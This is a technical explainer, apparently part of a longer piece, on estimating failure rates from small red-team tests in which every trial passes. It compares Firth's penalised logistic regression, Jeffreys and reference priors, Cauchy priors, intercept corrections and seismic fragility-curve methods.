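The leverages always sum to the number of coefficients. The model for the 20 passes has one coefficient, so each trial has a leverage of 1/20 and receives one-fortieth of a failure and one-fortieth of a pass. These additions again total half a failure and half a pass, and the layout of the spreadsheet no longer matters. In the six-trial sample, which has two coefficients, the leverages range from 0.31 to 0.37 and the additions total one failure and one pass. Since half of the added data are failures, the penalty pulls predicted rates towards 50%, which is a drawback when failures are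 rare.

When every group has its own failure rate, as in a comparison of two model versions, Firth's method adds half an observation to each cell of the table. In OpenAI's sandbox test, where GPT-6 Astra broke five of 14 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke none, this changes the estimated odds ratio from infinity to 16.8. For Irregular's seven Elite challenges, which neither model solved, the ratio changes from undefined (zero divided by zero) to 1.

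That second result looks sensible only because both models had the same number of trials. If one version of a model passed all of 20 trials and another passed all of five, the estimated failure rates would be 2.4% and 8.3%, with an odds ratio of 3.7, entirely because of the different sample sizes.

### The prior behind the penalty

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, so its logarithm is half the log determinant, plus a constant. Firth's penalty for logistic regression is the same half log determinant. Since the log posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log prior, apart from a constant, Firth's estimate is the peak of the posterior under this prior, on the scale of the logistic coefficients.

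An analyst can use the penalty without treating the Jeffreys prior as a statement of belief. *A modified score function for monotone likelihood* (2026) applies Firth's approach to medical data in which some patients are cured and never relapse. It notes the link to the Jeffreys prior but treats the estimation procedure as entirely frequentist.

For a single failure rate, the prior follows in one step from the information, n/(p(1 − p)). Its square root is proportional to

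p^(−½) (1 − p)^(−½),

which is the density of the Beta(½, ½) distribution without its constant, 1/π. The density is U-shaped, with more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. It gives a 14% chance that the failure rate is below 5%, compared with 5% under a uniform prior.

Multiplying by the binomial likelihood adds k to the first exponent and n − k to the second, so the posterior is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). After 0 failures in 20 trials it is Beta(½, 20½), which has a mean of 2.4%, a median of 1.1%, and an 85% probability that the failure rate is below 5%. The posterior mean of p happens to equal Firth's estimate, but Firth's estimate is the peak of the posterior density on the logit scale, and the peak moves when the scale changes.

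Jeffreys designed the prior so that the choice of scale would not affect the posterior. On the logit scale, the information is np(1 − p), so the rule gives a prior proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The other route is to start with the prior for p and convert it. Converting a density from p to its logit means multiplying by p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes as the logit changes:

p^(−½) (1 − p)^(−½) × p(1 − p) = √(p(1 − p)).

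An analyst who works with logits and one who works with failure rates will both find an 85% probability that the failure rate is below 5%.

### One posterior with several peaks

A density is probability per unit of scale. Converting to another scale stretches some regions and squeezes others, which changes where the density is highest without changing the probability of any range of failure rates. The table shows how much this matters for 0 failures in 20 trials. Every entry is an estimated failure rate, and the columns show the scale used to calculate it.

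| Method | Logit | Probit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the Jeffreys posterior | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Firth's bias reduction | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Median of the Jeffreys posterior | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Median bias reduction | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

On the failure-rate scale, the posterior density is proportional to p^(−½)(1 − p)^(19½), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. It therefore peaks at zero, the same useless estimate that maximum likelihood gives.

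On the probit scale, the information is nφ²/(Φ(1 − Φ)), where φ is the normal density and Φ the normal distribution function, both evaluated at β₀. The Jeffreys estimate is the value of β₀ that maximises

20 log(1 − Φ) + ½ log[φ²/(Φ(1 − Φ))],

which is about −2.10, or a failure rate of 1.8%. Kosmidis and Firth's finiteness proof covers this case too, because the probit information also goes to zero as β₀ diverges.

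The first two rows agree for the logit model but not for the probit model. Outside logistic regression, the Jeffreys penalty still gives finite estimates for the usual models but no longer performs Firth's bias correction. Solving Firth's original equation for the probit intercept gives −2.04, a failure rate of 2.1%. Kosmidis's 2009 paper notes that, for models with other links, the corrected equations generally do not correspond to any penalised likelihood. Someone who reports a "Firth-penalised probit model" therefore needs to say whether they used the Jeffreys penalty or Firth's original equation.

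Bias depends on the scale used to express the failure rate, so bias reduction does too. The observed share of failures, k/n, is already an unbiased estimate of p, so Firth's method makes no correction on that scale and returns 0% when every trial passes. Kosmidis (2013), in *Bias in parametric estimation*, advises scepticism about all such corrections when an analysis needs the same answer on every scale.

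*Median bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (2016) offers an alternative that mostly avoids the problem. The method is designed to give an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and this property still holds after a change of scale for any single coefficient. In a logistic model with only an intercept, the method is equivalent to using a third of Firth's penalty, which gives (k + 1/6)/(n + 1/3), or 0.8% for the 20 passes.

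The same sample gives estimates from 0% to 2.4%, so a penalised point estimate means little without its scale and method. If the aim is to report what the Jeffreys prior implies about p, the posterior median or the whole posterior is better than the peak.

### A comparison of two versions

Suppose the red team had also run 20 trials on the previous version of the model and recorded five failures. The sample is quasi-completely separated, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the odds ratio (old version to new) is infinite. Firth's method adds half an observation to each cell.

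| Version | Failures | Passes | Adjusted failures | Adjusted passes | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 | 15 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 26.2% |
| New | 0 | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 2.4% |

The estimated odds ratio is (5.5 × 20.5)/(15.5 × 0.5), or about 14.5. Its logarithm, 2.68, is the penalised coefficient.

The odds ratio is still biased, because Firth's correction applies to its logarithm. Kosmidis's 2021 review gives two further corrections with the same theoretical accuracy. One divides the odds ratio by 1 + v/2, where v is the estimated variance of the coefficient. The other multiplies it by 1 − v/2. Here v is 2.41, so the first gives 6.6 and the second gives −3.0, which is impossible for an odds ratio. The review reports a similarly impossible value, −192, in its own separated example. When v is this large, neither correction is very reliable, and the data barely determine the size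 of the odds ratio.

Whether the versions differ at all is an easier question, but two common tests give different answers. The Wald test uses the standard error, which comes from the information at the estimates:

√(1/(20 × 0.262 × 0.738) + 1/(20 × 0.024 × 0.976)) ≈ 1.55.

The ratio of the coefficient to its standard error is 2.68/1.55, or 1.72, and the p-value is 0.08.

The penalised likelihood-ratio test compares the maximum of ℓ* with its maximum when both versions have the same failure rate. The penalty has the same form in both fits. Apart from a constant, the maximum of ℓ* is −14.44 with separate rates and −17.22 with a shared rate of one in seven. Twice the difference is 5.57, which gives a p-value of 0.02 under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

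The likelihood-ratio test is significant at the usual 5% level, but the other test is not. Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on large-sample approximations, gives p = 0.047. This agrees with the likelihood-ratio test, though the evidence is weaker than that test's p-value suggests.

### Wald and profile intervals

The corresponding confidence intervals show why the tests disagree. The Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The profile interval contains every value that the penalised likelihood-ratio test does not reject at the 5% level. To test each value, the analyst fixes the coefficient there and re-estimates the other coefficients.

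| 95% interval | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.37 to 5.72 | 0.7 to 305 |
| Profile | 0.38 to 7.58 | 1.5 to about 2,000 |

The penalised log-likelihood falls faster below its maximum at 2.68 than above it. A coefficient closer to zero would mean that the two versions have similar failure rates, which would seldom produce 5 failures and 0. Increasing the coefficient makes little difference to the fit, because 20 passes are about as likely if the new version fails one time in a thousand as if it fails one time in a hundred. The Wald interval is symmetric, so it includes an odds ratio of 1 and its upper limit is too low.

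Heinze and Schemper find that penalised likelihood-ratio tests and profile intervals are often preferable to Wald tests and intervals, and a lopsided likelihood like this one is a good reason to prefer them.

Siino, Fasola and Muggeo, in *Inferential tools in penalized logistic regression for small and sparse data*, dispute part of this conclusion. They argue that the usual Wald test performs badly because its variance ignores the penalty's effect on how much the estimates vary. They recommend either a corrected "sandwich" variance or a score test, which measures how steeply the penalised log-likelihood slopes at the value under test. They simulated 5,000 samples of 20 observations, with a pass/fail outcome and one predictor with a true coefficient of 1.5, and found the following coverage for 95% intervals.

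| Interval | Two-valued predictor | Normally distributed predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Wald | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Sandwich Wald | 96.2% | 90.1% |
| Profile | 97.6% | 96.1% |
| Score | 95.5% | 92.9% |

With a two-valued predictor, the score interval has coverage closest to 95% and is about 30% narrower than the profile interval. With a normally distributed predictor, both recommended intervals miss the true value too often, while the profile interval does not. These results are a good reason to consider a score test for comparing two groups, but only a weak reason to abandon profile intervals in general.

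In the two-version example, the sandwich variance only reduces the Wald p-value from 0.08 to 0.07, so the wrong variance explains little of the disagreement between the Wald and likelihood-ratio tests. The score test gives 0.02, as the likelihood-ratio test does.

### Where both kinds of interval fail

Kosmidis and Firth warn that neither Wald nor profile intervals can maintain their nominal coverage for every true coefficient. A pass/fail experiment with fixed predictors has a finite number of possible results, and Firth's method gives a finite estimate and finite interval limits for each one. No interval can therefore extend past the most extreme of these limits. If the true coefficient is beyond that limit, no possible sample gives an interval that contains it, and coverage is zero. Raising the confidence level moves the limit further out but does not remove it.

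With 20 trials and only an intercept, the confidence limits are lowest when every trial passes. The 95% Wald interval then extends down to a logit of −6.59 (a failure rate of 0.14%), and the profile interval extends down to −8.56 (0.02%). If the model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, both intervals wrongly exclude it in every possible sample, which makes the model look worse than it is. When every trial fails, the intervals likewise exclude rates very close to 100%.

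SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* presents a simulation as a success for Firth's method, although every one of the method's profile intervals missed the true value. The simulation generated 1,000 tables of 100 observations each, with an event that was almost impossible in one of two groups. The true coefficient was 16, or an odds ratio of about 8.9 million. Firth's odds ratio estimates averaged 232, and the highest upper limit of any profile interval was 111,317. The exact intervals had no upper limit, so they avoided this problem, but the exact point estimates averaged only 152.

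The penalised intervals still correctly showed that the groups differed, since the lowest of their lower limits was an odds ratio of 10.4. The penalty made their upper limits finite, as the tables contained no evidence against an even larger odds ratio.

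## How far the penalty or prior decides the answer

When a sample is separated, the data limit a coefficient in only one direction. Any limit in the other direction, and so any finite estimate, comes from the penalty or the prior. Critics of Firth's method accept that analysts have to add something to the data, but object that the Jeffreys prior is a strong assumption that many analysts make without noticing.

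### What the data leave open

In an example from CTSpedia's *Infinite Estimates*, a guide for medical researchers, an outcome occurred in 10 of 20 people without a risk factor and in all 20 people with it. Without a penalty, the 95% profile interval for the odds ratio runs from 8.4 to infinity. Firth's method gives an odds ratio of 41. The data are good evidence that the odds ratio is above 8, but they give no reason to prefer 41 to 400, which fits them slightly better.

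Rainey (2016) proves this in general form in the technical appendix to *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*. As a coefficient moves further in the direction of separation, the likelihood levels off. Beyond that point, the likelihood only scales the prior by a constant, so the posterior has the same shape as the prior.

Twenty passes in 20 trials are almost as probable at a failure rate of one in a thousand as at one in a million. An analyst who thought those two rates equally plausible before the test should still find them almost equally plausible afterwards.

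### The pull towards one half

Kosmidis and Firth also proved that the penalty moves the predicted failure rates, as a group, closer to 50% than maximum likelihood does. This happens because the determinant of the information is largest when every coefficient is zero, which gives every trial a predicted failure rate of 50%. Single coefficients usually shrink too, but not always, because the theorem defines closeness by the determinant rather than by ordinary distance.

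Firth's penalty is ½ log |X′WX|. Replacing the ½ with another positive number a changes the strength of the penalty and still gives finite estimates. With only an intercept, the estimated failure rate after k failures in n trials is (k + a)/(n + 2a).

| Strength a | Where it comes from | 0 failures in 20 | 0 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Elgmati and colleagues, for predicting rare events | 0.5% | 0.05% |
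| 1/6 | Median bias reduction | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1/2 | Firth's penalty | 2.4% | 0.25% |

An analyst can't use an all-pass sample to choose between these values. Analysts usually tune a penalty by cross-validation, which leaves out some trials and checks how well a model fitted to the rest predicts them. Here every omitted trial is a pass, so weaker penalties always score better, and no penalty scores best. Kosmidis and Firth describe the choice of a as an open research topic even for ordinary data.

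A pull towards 50% is a strong assumption if failures are rare. A red team that expects one failure in a thousand trials would hardly start by adding half a failure and half a pass to its data. After an all-pass sample, the pull probably errs on the side of caution, because it makes the model look worse. In a test of dangerous capability where all 20 trials fail, the same pull lowers the estimated failure rate from 100% to 97.6% and makes the model look slightly less dangerous.

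### A clean record that looks worse

Suppose the new version of a model passed all 20 of its trials, while the old version failed 3 of 1,000. Firth's method gives the new version a failure rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and the old version a rate of 3.5/1,001, or 0.35%. The new version's estimated rate is about seven times higher, even though it never failed. It would need a total of 143 trials with no failures for its estimate to fall below the old version's.

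The trials contain almost no evidence that either version is better. A model with a 0.3% failure rate would pass all 20 trials 94% of the time. The reversed order comes from the Jeffreys prior, which in this comparison treats the two failure rates as independent and gives each the same U-shaped distribution. If the old version's rate were known to be 0.3%, the prior would give the new version a 97% chance of being worse before its first trial, and 20 passes would lower that chance only to 73%.

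Two models that pass every trial also get different estimated failure rates if one had more trials than the other. The estimate after 20 trials is nearly ten times the estimate after 200. Ranking such models by these estimates would therefore rank them by how many trials each had received.

Political scientists have had the same problem with real data. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, showed that Firth's method can reverse the direction of an effect when a large data set has a rare outcome and a rare predictor. One data set follows pairs of countries over time. It has 805 observations in which both countries had nuclear weapons, and none of them includes a war between the two. The other 454,814 observations include 62 wars. Firth's method nevertheless makes war about 4.5 times as likely between two nuclear powers. (Beiser-McGrath gives a figure of six, which comes from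 rounded rates.)

The reversed effect can even be statistically significant. In data on economic sanctions, none of the 26 observations in which sanctions began included a war, while the other 368,513 included 32 wars. Firth's method still gave sanctions a coefficient of 5.37 (95% interval 0.52 to 7.37), an odds ratio of more than 200 in favour of war. When Beiser-McGrath added control variables, the coefficient fell to 4.07 and its interval included zero.

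At the background rate of war, 26 observations would contain no war 99.8% of the time, so this table can't show whether sanctions matter. A likelihood-ratio test without the penalty gives a far more sensible p-value of 0.95, so the false result comes from the penalty rather than the test. *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey, 2024) argues that unpenalised likelihood-ratio and score tests behave normally under separation, so researchers who only want to test a coefficient don't need a prior.

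### Choosing a prior by what it implies

Researchers who want an estimate still need a penalty or a prior. In a 2016 paper, Rainey grants that the Jeffreys prior has the advantage of being automatic but finds that it often adds too much information. It can give smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors, which treat large effects as unlikely. Rainey wants researchers to choose a prior from what they know about the subject and to check how much the results depend on that choice.

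Few people have intuitions about log odds, so Rainey translates the prior into more familiar quantities. The analyst keeps the other coefficients at their maximum likelihood estimates and looks only at the part of the prior that lies in the direction of separation, which Rainey calls the partial prior distribution.

The table below applies different priors to the previous section's comparison, in which the old version failed 5 of 20 trials and the new version failed none. The old version's failure rate stays at 25%. Each prior is centred on zero and describes how much lower the new version's log odds of failure might be. The last column gives the peak of the posterior on the logit scale.

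| Prior on the coefficient | Median failure rate before the test | 5% chance that the rate is below | Estimate after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 14.5% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 5.8% | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.8% |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 2.7% | 1 in 100 trillion | 2.0% |

The same 20 passes give estimates from 0.8% to 7.3%. A red team could reasonably reject the first prior if developers often cut failure rates tenfold between versions, because that prior gives such a cut a very low probability. It might also reject the Cauchy prior, which puts a 5% probability on a failure rate too low ever to measure.

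The drawback is that somebody has to defend the choice of row. A developer and an outside tester could pick different rows from the same table, and the developer has an obvious interest in choosing the third.

### Cauchy priors

Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, wanted a default prior that contained some information about typical effects. They noted that a change of 5 on the logit scale would move a probability from 1% to 50%, and that few predictors have effects this large. They therefore gave each coefficient an independent Cauchy prior, centred on zero with a scale of 2.5. The Cauchy distribution looks like a normal distribution with much heavier tails, so it puts most of its weight on modest effects but still allows very large ones.

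The prior's scale has a consistent meaning only if the predictors are on comparable scales, so Gelman and colleagues first shift every predictor to have a mean of zero and rescale those with more than two values to a standard deviation of 0.5. They give the intercept a wider prior, with a scale of 10, because some outcomes are rare. They interpret this as expecting the probability for an average case to lie between 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻⁹.

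The model for the 20 passes has only an intercept, and with the paper's default Cauchy prior for intercepts, the posterior peaks at a failure rate of 0.4%. With the paper's default scale of 2.5 for other coefficients, it would peak at 1.8%. Describing an analysis as using "a Cauchy prior" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

Cauchy priors work better for comparing two groups. The prior for the difference between the groups is centred on zero whatever the background rate, so it favours neither. With these priors, Beiser-McGrath's sanctions coefficient falls from 5.37 to −0.1, and its 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 4.32. The posterior looks much like the prior, as it should when the data contain so little information.

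This protection depends on how the analyst sets up the model. Beiser-McGrath notes that the reversal can return if the model has a separate coefficient for each group and no intercept. With a scale of 2.5 for both groups, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% for the version that passed all 20 trials and 0.33% for the one that failed 3 of 1,000, so the order is wrong again.

All these estimates are posterior peaks. Many Bayesian programs report posterior means instead. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) proved in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* that these means may not exist with Cauchy priors. A coefficient has no posterior mean if its predictor is a "solitary separator", one that can separate the sample while every other predictor has a weight of zero. This is because the posterior keeps the prior's tail in the direction of separation, as Rainey explains,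 and a Cauchy tail is too heavy to have a mean.

In an all-pass sample, the intercept is a solitary separator, so its posterior mean doesn't exist, whatever other predictors the model includes. A sampling program will still print an average, but that average won't converge as the program draws more samples. The posterior mean of the failure rate does exist, because the rate must lie between 0 and 1.

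When only the new version has a clean record, the problem is easier to fix, by centring the predictor. A predictor coded 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one is a solitary separator, but after centring it takes both negative and positive values and no longer separates the sample alone. Ghosh and colleagues still advise against Cauchy priors for separated data. In their simulations, these priors produced some enormous coefficients even when the posterior means existed, and the standard sampler was very slow. Normal priors gave more reasonable coefficients and about equally good predictions.

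### Correcting the intercept

Puhr and colleagues keep Firth's coefficients and try to repair the predicted rates. In their simulations, Firth's method overestimated the average rate of a rare event by up to 19.4%. Their correction, called FLIC (Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction), has three steps:

1. Fit the model with Firth's penalty.
2. For each trial, calculate the weighted sum of the predictors, leaving out the intercept.
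3. Keep those sums fixed and estimate a new intercept by maximum likelihood.

FLIC makes the average predicted rate equal the observed rate. In one example, 5 of 100 people in one group and 1 of 5 in another had the event, or 5.7% overall. Firth's method predicts rates of 5.4% and 25% for the two groups, an average of 6.4% across all 105 people. FLIC predicts 4.9% and 22.8%, which brings the average back to 5.7%.

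FLIC can't help with the 20 passes, because its last step repeats the maximum likelihood calculation that already failed. With no failures, the new intercept goes to minus infinity. FLIC restores the observed average, which is zero, the same estimate that the penalty was supposed to replace.

Puhr and colleagues also propose Firth's logistic regression with added covariate (FLAC). It treats Firth's method as adding artificial observations, and gives them their own intercept so that they affect the coefficients but not the average rate. FLAC also estimates a failure rate of zero when every trial passes. The log-F(1,1) prior, which Rusch and colleagues list as another remedy for separation, gives the same estimate if the analyst applies it to every coefficient except the intercept, as its proponents advise.

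The next table shows the methods' results for the two comparisons earlier in this section. The Cauchy row uses Gelman and colleagues' scales and a centred predictor.

| Method | New version, 0 of 20 | Old version, 3 of 1,000 | Model A, 0 of 20 | Model B, 0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0% | 0.30% | 0% | 0% |
| Firth | 2.4% | 0.35% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| FLIC | 1.8% | 0.26% | 0% | 0% |
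| FLAC | 0.21% | 0.30% | 0% | 0% |
| Cauchy priors | 0.26% | 0.30% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

FLIC still makes the new version look about seven times worse than the old one because it keeps Firth's coefficient. FLAC and the Cauchy priors rank the versions correctly and show only a small difference between them, which is reasonable after 20 trials.

Only the Cauchy priors treat models A and B alike and still estimate failure rates above zero. They do so by pooling all 220 passes, which in effect assumes that the models are the same until one fails. The 0.04% estimate still depends heavily on the intercept prior's scale of 10.

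The evidence for FLIC and FLAC comes from much larger tests than most red teams run. Every simulated scenario had more than 20 expected events, and Puhr and colleagues left out the few samples with separation. Both improved predictions under those conditions, but the simulations don't show how well the corrections work on separated data.

### The case for the penalty

Some of these criticisms concern poor performance at a task Firth's method wasn't designed for. Firth set out to reduce the bias of coefficients, and his method does this well. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations with real effects, it had the lowest average bias of the methods they compared in 28 of 36 scenarios. There is little reason to avoid it when estimating how much each extra message raises an attacker's odds of success, provided the data include a fair number of failures.

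Firth's penalty has no scale for the analyst to set, so two analysts who fit the same logistic regression to the same trials will get the same estimates. Neither can adjust the penalty until the result looks good, which matters if the developer being tested also does the analysis.

Some penalty is usually better than none. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) simulated rare events with three predictors. With 100 observations and an event rate of about 1%, in many samples every observation had the same outcome, and ordinary logistic regression was often unstable. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the coefficients, gave finite and more stable predictions. *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) found that penalised and other robust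 methods reduced false positives in trials of up to 150 patients but missed more real effects.

Defenders of the penalty can add that it matters less as data accumulate. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026), which uses Firth's method to estimate the difficulty of new exam questions from small samples, gives the standard argument. The log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the penalty stays roughly the same size, so the penalty does not change the value that the estimates approach as the sample grows.

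Puhr and colleagues' results support this, but also show that the number of events matters more than the number of observations. At an event rate of 5%, Firth's method overestimated the average rate by 18.2% with 500 observations and by 3.1% with 3,000. At an event rate of 1%, it overestimated the average rate by 17.9% even with 3,000 observations. The expected number of events is similar in the 18.2% and 17.9% cases, at 25 and 30.

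More data can make a comparison worse if all of it goes to one group. Beiser-McGrath simulated a rare group with 50 passes and no failures, and a common group with 50 failures and a varying number of passes. Firth's coefficient correctly indicated a lower failure rate in the rare group when the common group had 1,000 passes, but a higher one when it had 100,000. A developer would create the same imbalance by continuing to collect trials on an old model while testing each new one only 20 times.

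When a model passes every trial in a single sample, Firth's estimate of the failure rate approaches zero as the passes accumulate, but it remains about three times the estimate from median bias reduction, however many trials there are. After 20,000 passes and no failures, Firth's method would predict about 25 failures in the next million uses, and median bias reduction would predict about 8.

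## Reference priors and a case where the Jeffreys prior fails

Twenty passes don't determine how strong a penalty should be, so some statisticians have looked for a general principle for choosing it. In 1979 José Bernardo proposed the reference prior, the prior under which an analyst expects to learn the most from the data. For a single failure rate, this is again the Jeffreys prior. But engineers who used the same reasoning to study equipment in earthquakes found that they got no valid posterior when a sample had no failures, only failures, or failures and survivals that were perfectly separated.

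### Measuring what a trial can teach

Each possible result x would change the prior π(p) into a different posterior π(p | x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of that change, and the mutual information is its average over the results that the analyst expects:

I(π) = Σₓ P(x) ∫ π(p | x) log[π(p | x)/π(p)] dp,

where P(x) is the probability of result x, averaged over the prior. An analyst who is already sure that the failure rate is 2% expects to learn nothing, so that prior has a mutual information of zero.

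The table compares three priors before a single trial. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question.

| Prior | Expected information from one trial | Mean failure rate after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.28 bits | 33% |
| Jeffreys | 0.44 bits | 25% |
| Half on 0%, half on 100% | 1 bit | 0% |

Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* that the last prior has the highest value possible. It also leads to the same mistake as maximum likelihood, because one pass makes the analyst certain that the model never fails. With more trials, the best prior puts some weight on rates between 0% and 100%, but it still consists of separate points. It approaches the smooth Jeffreys prior only as the number of trials grows.

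Bernardo avoided these point priors by imagining k repetitions of the whole experiment and letting k go to infinity. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) made this idea precise. It also requires the prior to be continuous and positive everywhere, on the grounds that nobody would accept any other prior as objective.

Mattingly and colleagues object that real experiments are finite, and they prefer the point priors for statistical models with many parameters that the data barely determine. That preference is hard to accept for red-team tests, because a prior with a lump of probability at a failure rate of exactly zero lets a short run of passes produce substantial confidence that the tested model never fails.

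### Why the answer is usually the Jeffreys prior

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the reference prior of a single parameter θ. Start with almost any convenient prior, and for each value of θ calculate

fₖ(θ) = exp(average of log π(θ | data from k repetitions)),

taking the average over data that θ itself would generate. The reference prior is the limit of fₖ(θ)/fₖ(θ₀) as k grows, where θ₀ is any fixed value.

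In most ordinary models, the posterior after many repetitions is close to a normal distribution with variance 1/(k·i(θ)), where i(θ) is the Fisher information from one experiment. The average log density at the true value is then ½ log(k·i(θ)/2π) − ½, so

fₖ(θ) ≈ √(k·i(θ)/(2πe)).

Dividing by fₖ(θ₀) leaves the Jeffreys prior, √i(θ), up to a constant factor. For a single failure rate, this prior is the Beta(½, ½) distribution.

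The Fisher information also explains why this distribution is U-shaped. It measures how easily an experiment can tell neighbouring failure rates apart, in units of standard deviations. For 20 trials, the range from 0% to 100% is about 14 standard deviations long. The stretch from 0% to 5% takes up 2.0 of them, while 50% to 55% takes up 0.45. The Jeffreys prior assigns equal probability to stretches of equal length on this scale, so it puts more probability near 0% and 100%. Running 200 trials instead of 20 lengthens every stretch by the same factor, so the prior doesn't change.

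With several parameters, Bernardo and his co-authors recommend maximising the information about one parameter at a time, because maximising it for all of them together can lead to paradoxes. The choice can also determine whether the posterior is proper, meaning that it has a finite total. Van Biesbroeck (2024), in *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference*, discusses a bell curve with different widths to the left and right of its peak. The joint Jeffreys prior for the peak and the two widths gives an improper posterior, but treating the widths first, with the peak held fixed, gives a prior with a proper posterior.

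### What "objective" means

Statisticians call reference priors objective because conclusions drawn with them depend only on the assumed model and the data. The analyst still has to choose the model, and in a model with predictors, the prior can also depend on how the testers choose the test conditions. An objective prior can still influence the results substantially. The Jeffreys prior is objective in this sense, and it produces the reversed rankings described in the previous section.

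Berger and colleagues also require a reference prior to be "permissible". This means that the posterior must be proper for every possible data set, and that restricting the parameter to a very large but bounded range must give nearly the same posterior, on average over the data.

An example from Fraser, Monette and Ng shows that a proper posterior alone is not enough. The unknown θ is a positive whole number, and the observation x is θ/2 rounded down, 2θ or 2θ + 1, each with probability one third. With a uniform prior, the posterior is proper and assigns probability two thirds to θ being 2x or 2x + 1. But θ is one of those two values only when x is θ/2 rounded down, which happens a third of the time.

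The Jeffreys prior can also violate the first condition. Suppose each observation comes, with equal probability, from a normal distribution centred on an unknown θ or from one centred on zero. However large θ is, the whole sample could have come from the distribution centred on zero, so the likelihood never falls below some positive number. The Jeffreys prior for this model doesn't fall towards zero either, so the product of the two has an infinite integral. Berger and colleagues describe such failures as very rare in models with one parameter, but the earthquake model has two.

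### Fragility curves

Engineers at nuclear plants need to know how likely a piece of equipment is to fail in an earthquake of a given strength. They put the equipment on a shaking table, or simulate it, and may learn only whether it failed or survived. The usual model for the failure probability at shaking intensity a is

P(failure) = Φ((log a − log α)/β).

The resulting graph is called a fragility curve. The median α is the intensity at which the equipment fails half the time, and the spread β determines how gradually the failure probability rises. When β is 0.3, the intensity must roughly triple to raise the probability from 2.5% to 97.5%, whereas a 4% increase is enough when β is 0.01. The model is a probit regression on log intensity with a slope of 1/β, so the infinite slope under complete separation corresponds to β = 0. For a red team, the equivalent of intensity would be the effort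 put into an attack.

In *Reference prior for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves*, Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2023) derived the Jeffreys prior for this model. They average the Fisher information over the earthquakes the plant might experience, so the prior depends on the local seismic hazard and not on the equipment. They see this as a practical advantage, because one calculation serves every component in the plant.

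It also means the prior contains a definite guess about the equipment. The prior for α resembles the distribution of shaking intensities and has the same median, so before any tests, a sturdy valve and a delicate relay both have an expected median near the intensity of a typical earthquake.

### Three samples without a valid posterior

Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2025), in *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves*, call the likelihood degenerate for three types of sample:

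- no test ends in failure;
- every test ends in failure;
- some intensity divides all the failures from all the survivals.

The three cases are the all-pass sample, the all-fail sample and complete separation by intensity. The posterior is improper in each because of how the prior and the likelihood behave at extreme values of β when α is held fixed. In the table, k is the number of tests and c is a positive number that depends on the data and α.

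| | β near zero | β very large |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | Grows like 1/β | Falls like 1/β³ |
| Likelihood, overlapping sample | Vanishes roughly like e^(−c/β²) | Approaches 1/2ᵏ |
| Likelihood, degenerate sample | Approaches 1 for some α | Approaches 1/2ᵏ |

When the sample overlaps, steepening the curve makes at least one result less and less probable, and the likelihood falls faster than the prior grows.

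Now suppose that all 20 tests end in survival. If α is above every tested intensity, the likelihood approaches 1 as the curve gets steeper, so it doesn't offset the prior's growth. The posterior is therefore roughly proportional to 1/β near zero. The integral of 1/β is log 10, or about 2.3, from 0.1 to 1, from 0.01 to 0.1, and over every further tenfold step towards zero. There are infinitely many such steps, so the total is infinite and the posterior can't be scaled to give probabilities that sum to 1.

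An analyst could avoid this by excluding values of β below some small cut-off, but the answer would depend on the cut-off. As the cut-off approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to curves that are almost steps, so the Jeffreys prior gives the same kind of curve as maximum likelihood.

Quasi-complete separation, where both a failure and a survival occur exactly at the dividing intensity, does not cause this problem. A steep curve then fits well only if its median is within about β of the tie. The range of suitable medians shrinks in proportion to β, which cancels the 1/β in the prior. Exact ties should almost never occur when intensities vary continuously.

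Other common priors for β do worse. Engineers previously used a prior proportional to 1/β at every value of β. After 20 tests, the likelihood at very large β approaches about one in a million rather than zero, so the integral of the likelihood times this prior diverges for every possible sample, including overlapping ones. The prior is therefore a poor default even when a test produces plenty of failures.

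### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Van Biesbroeck and colleagues wrote that the Jeffreys posterior is proper and does not lead to step-shaped curves. They conceded in an appendix that the three types of sample are exceptions and lead to improper posteriors. In 2025, Van Biesbroeck and colleagues focused on these exceptions and claimed a proper posterior only for non-degenerate samples. The method fails for 20 survivals, but someone who read only the 2023 abstract would expect it to work.

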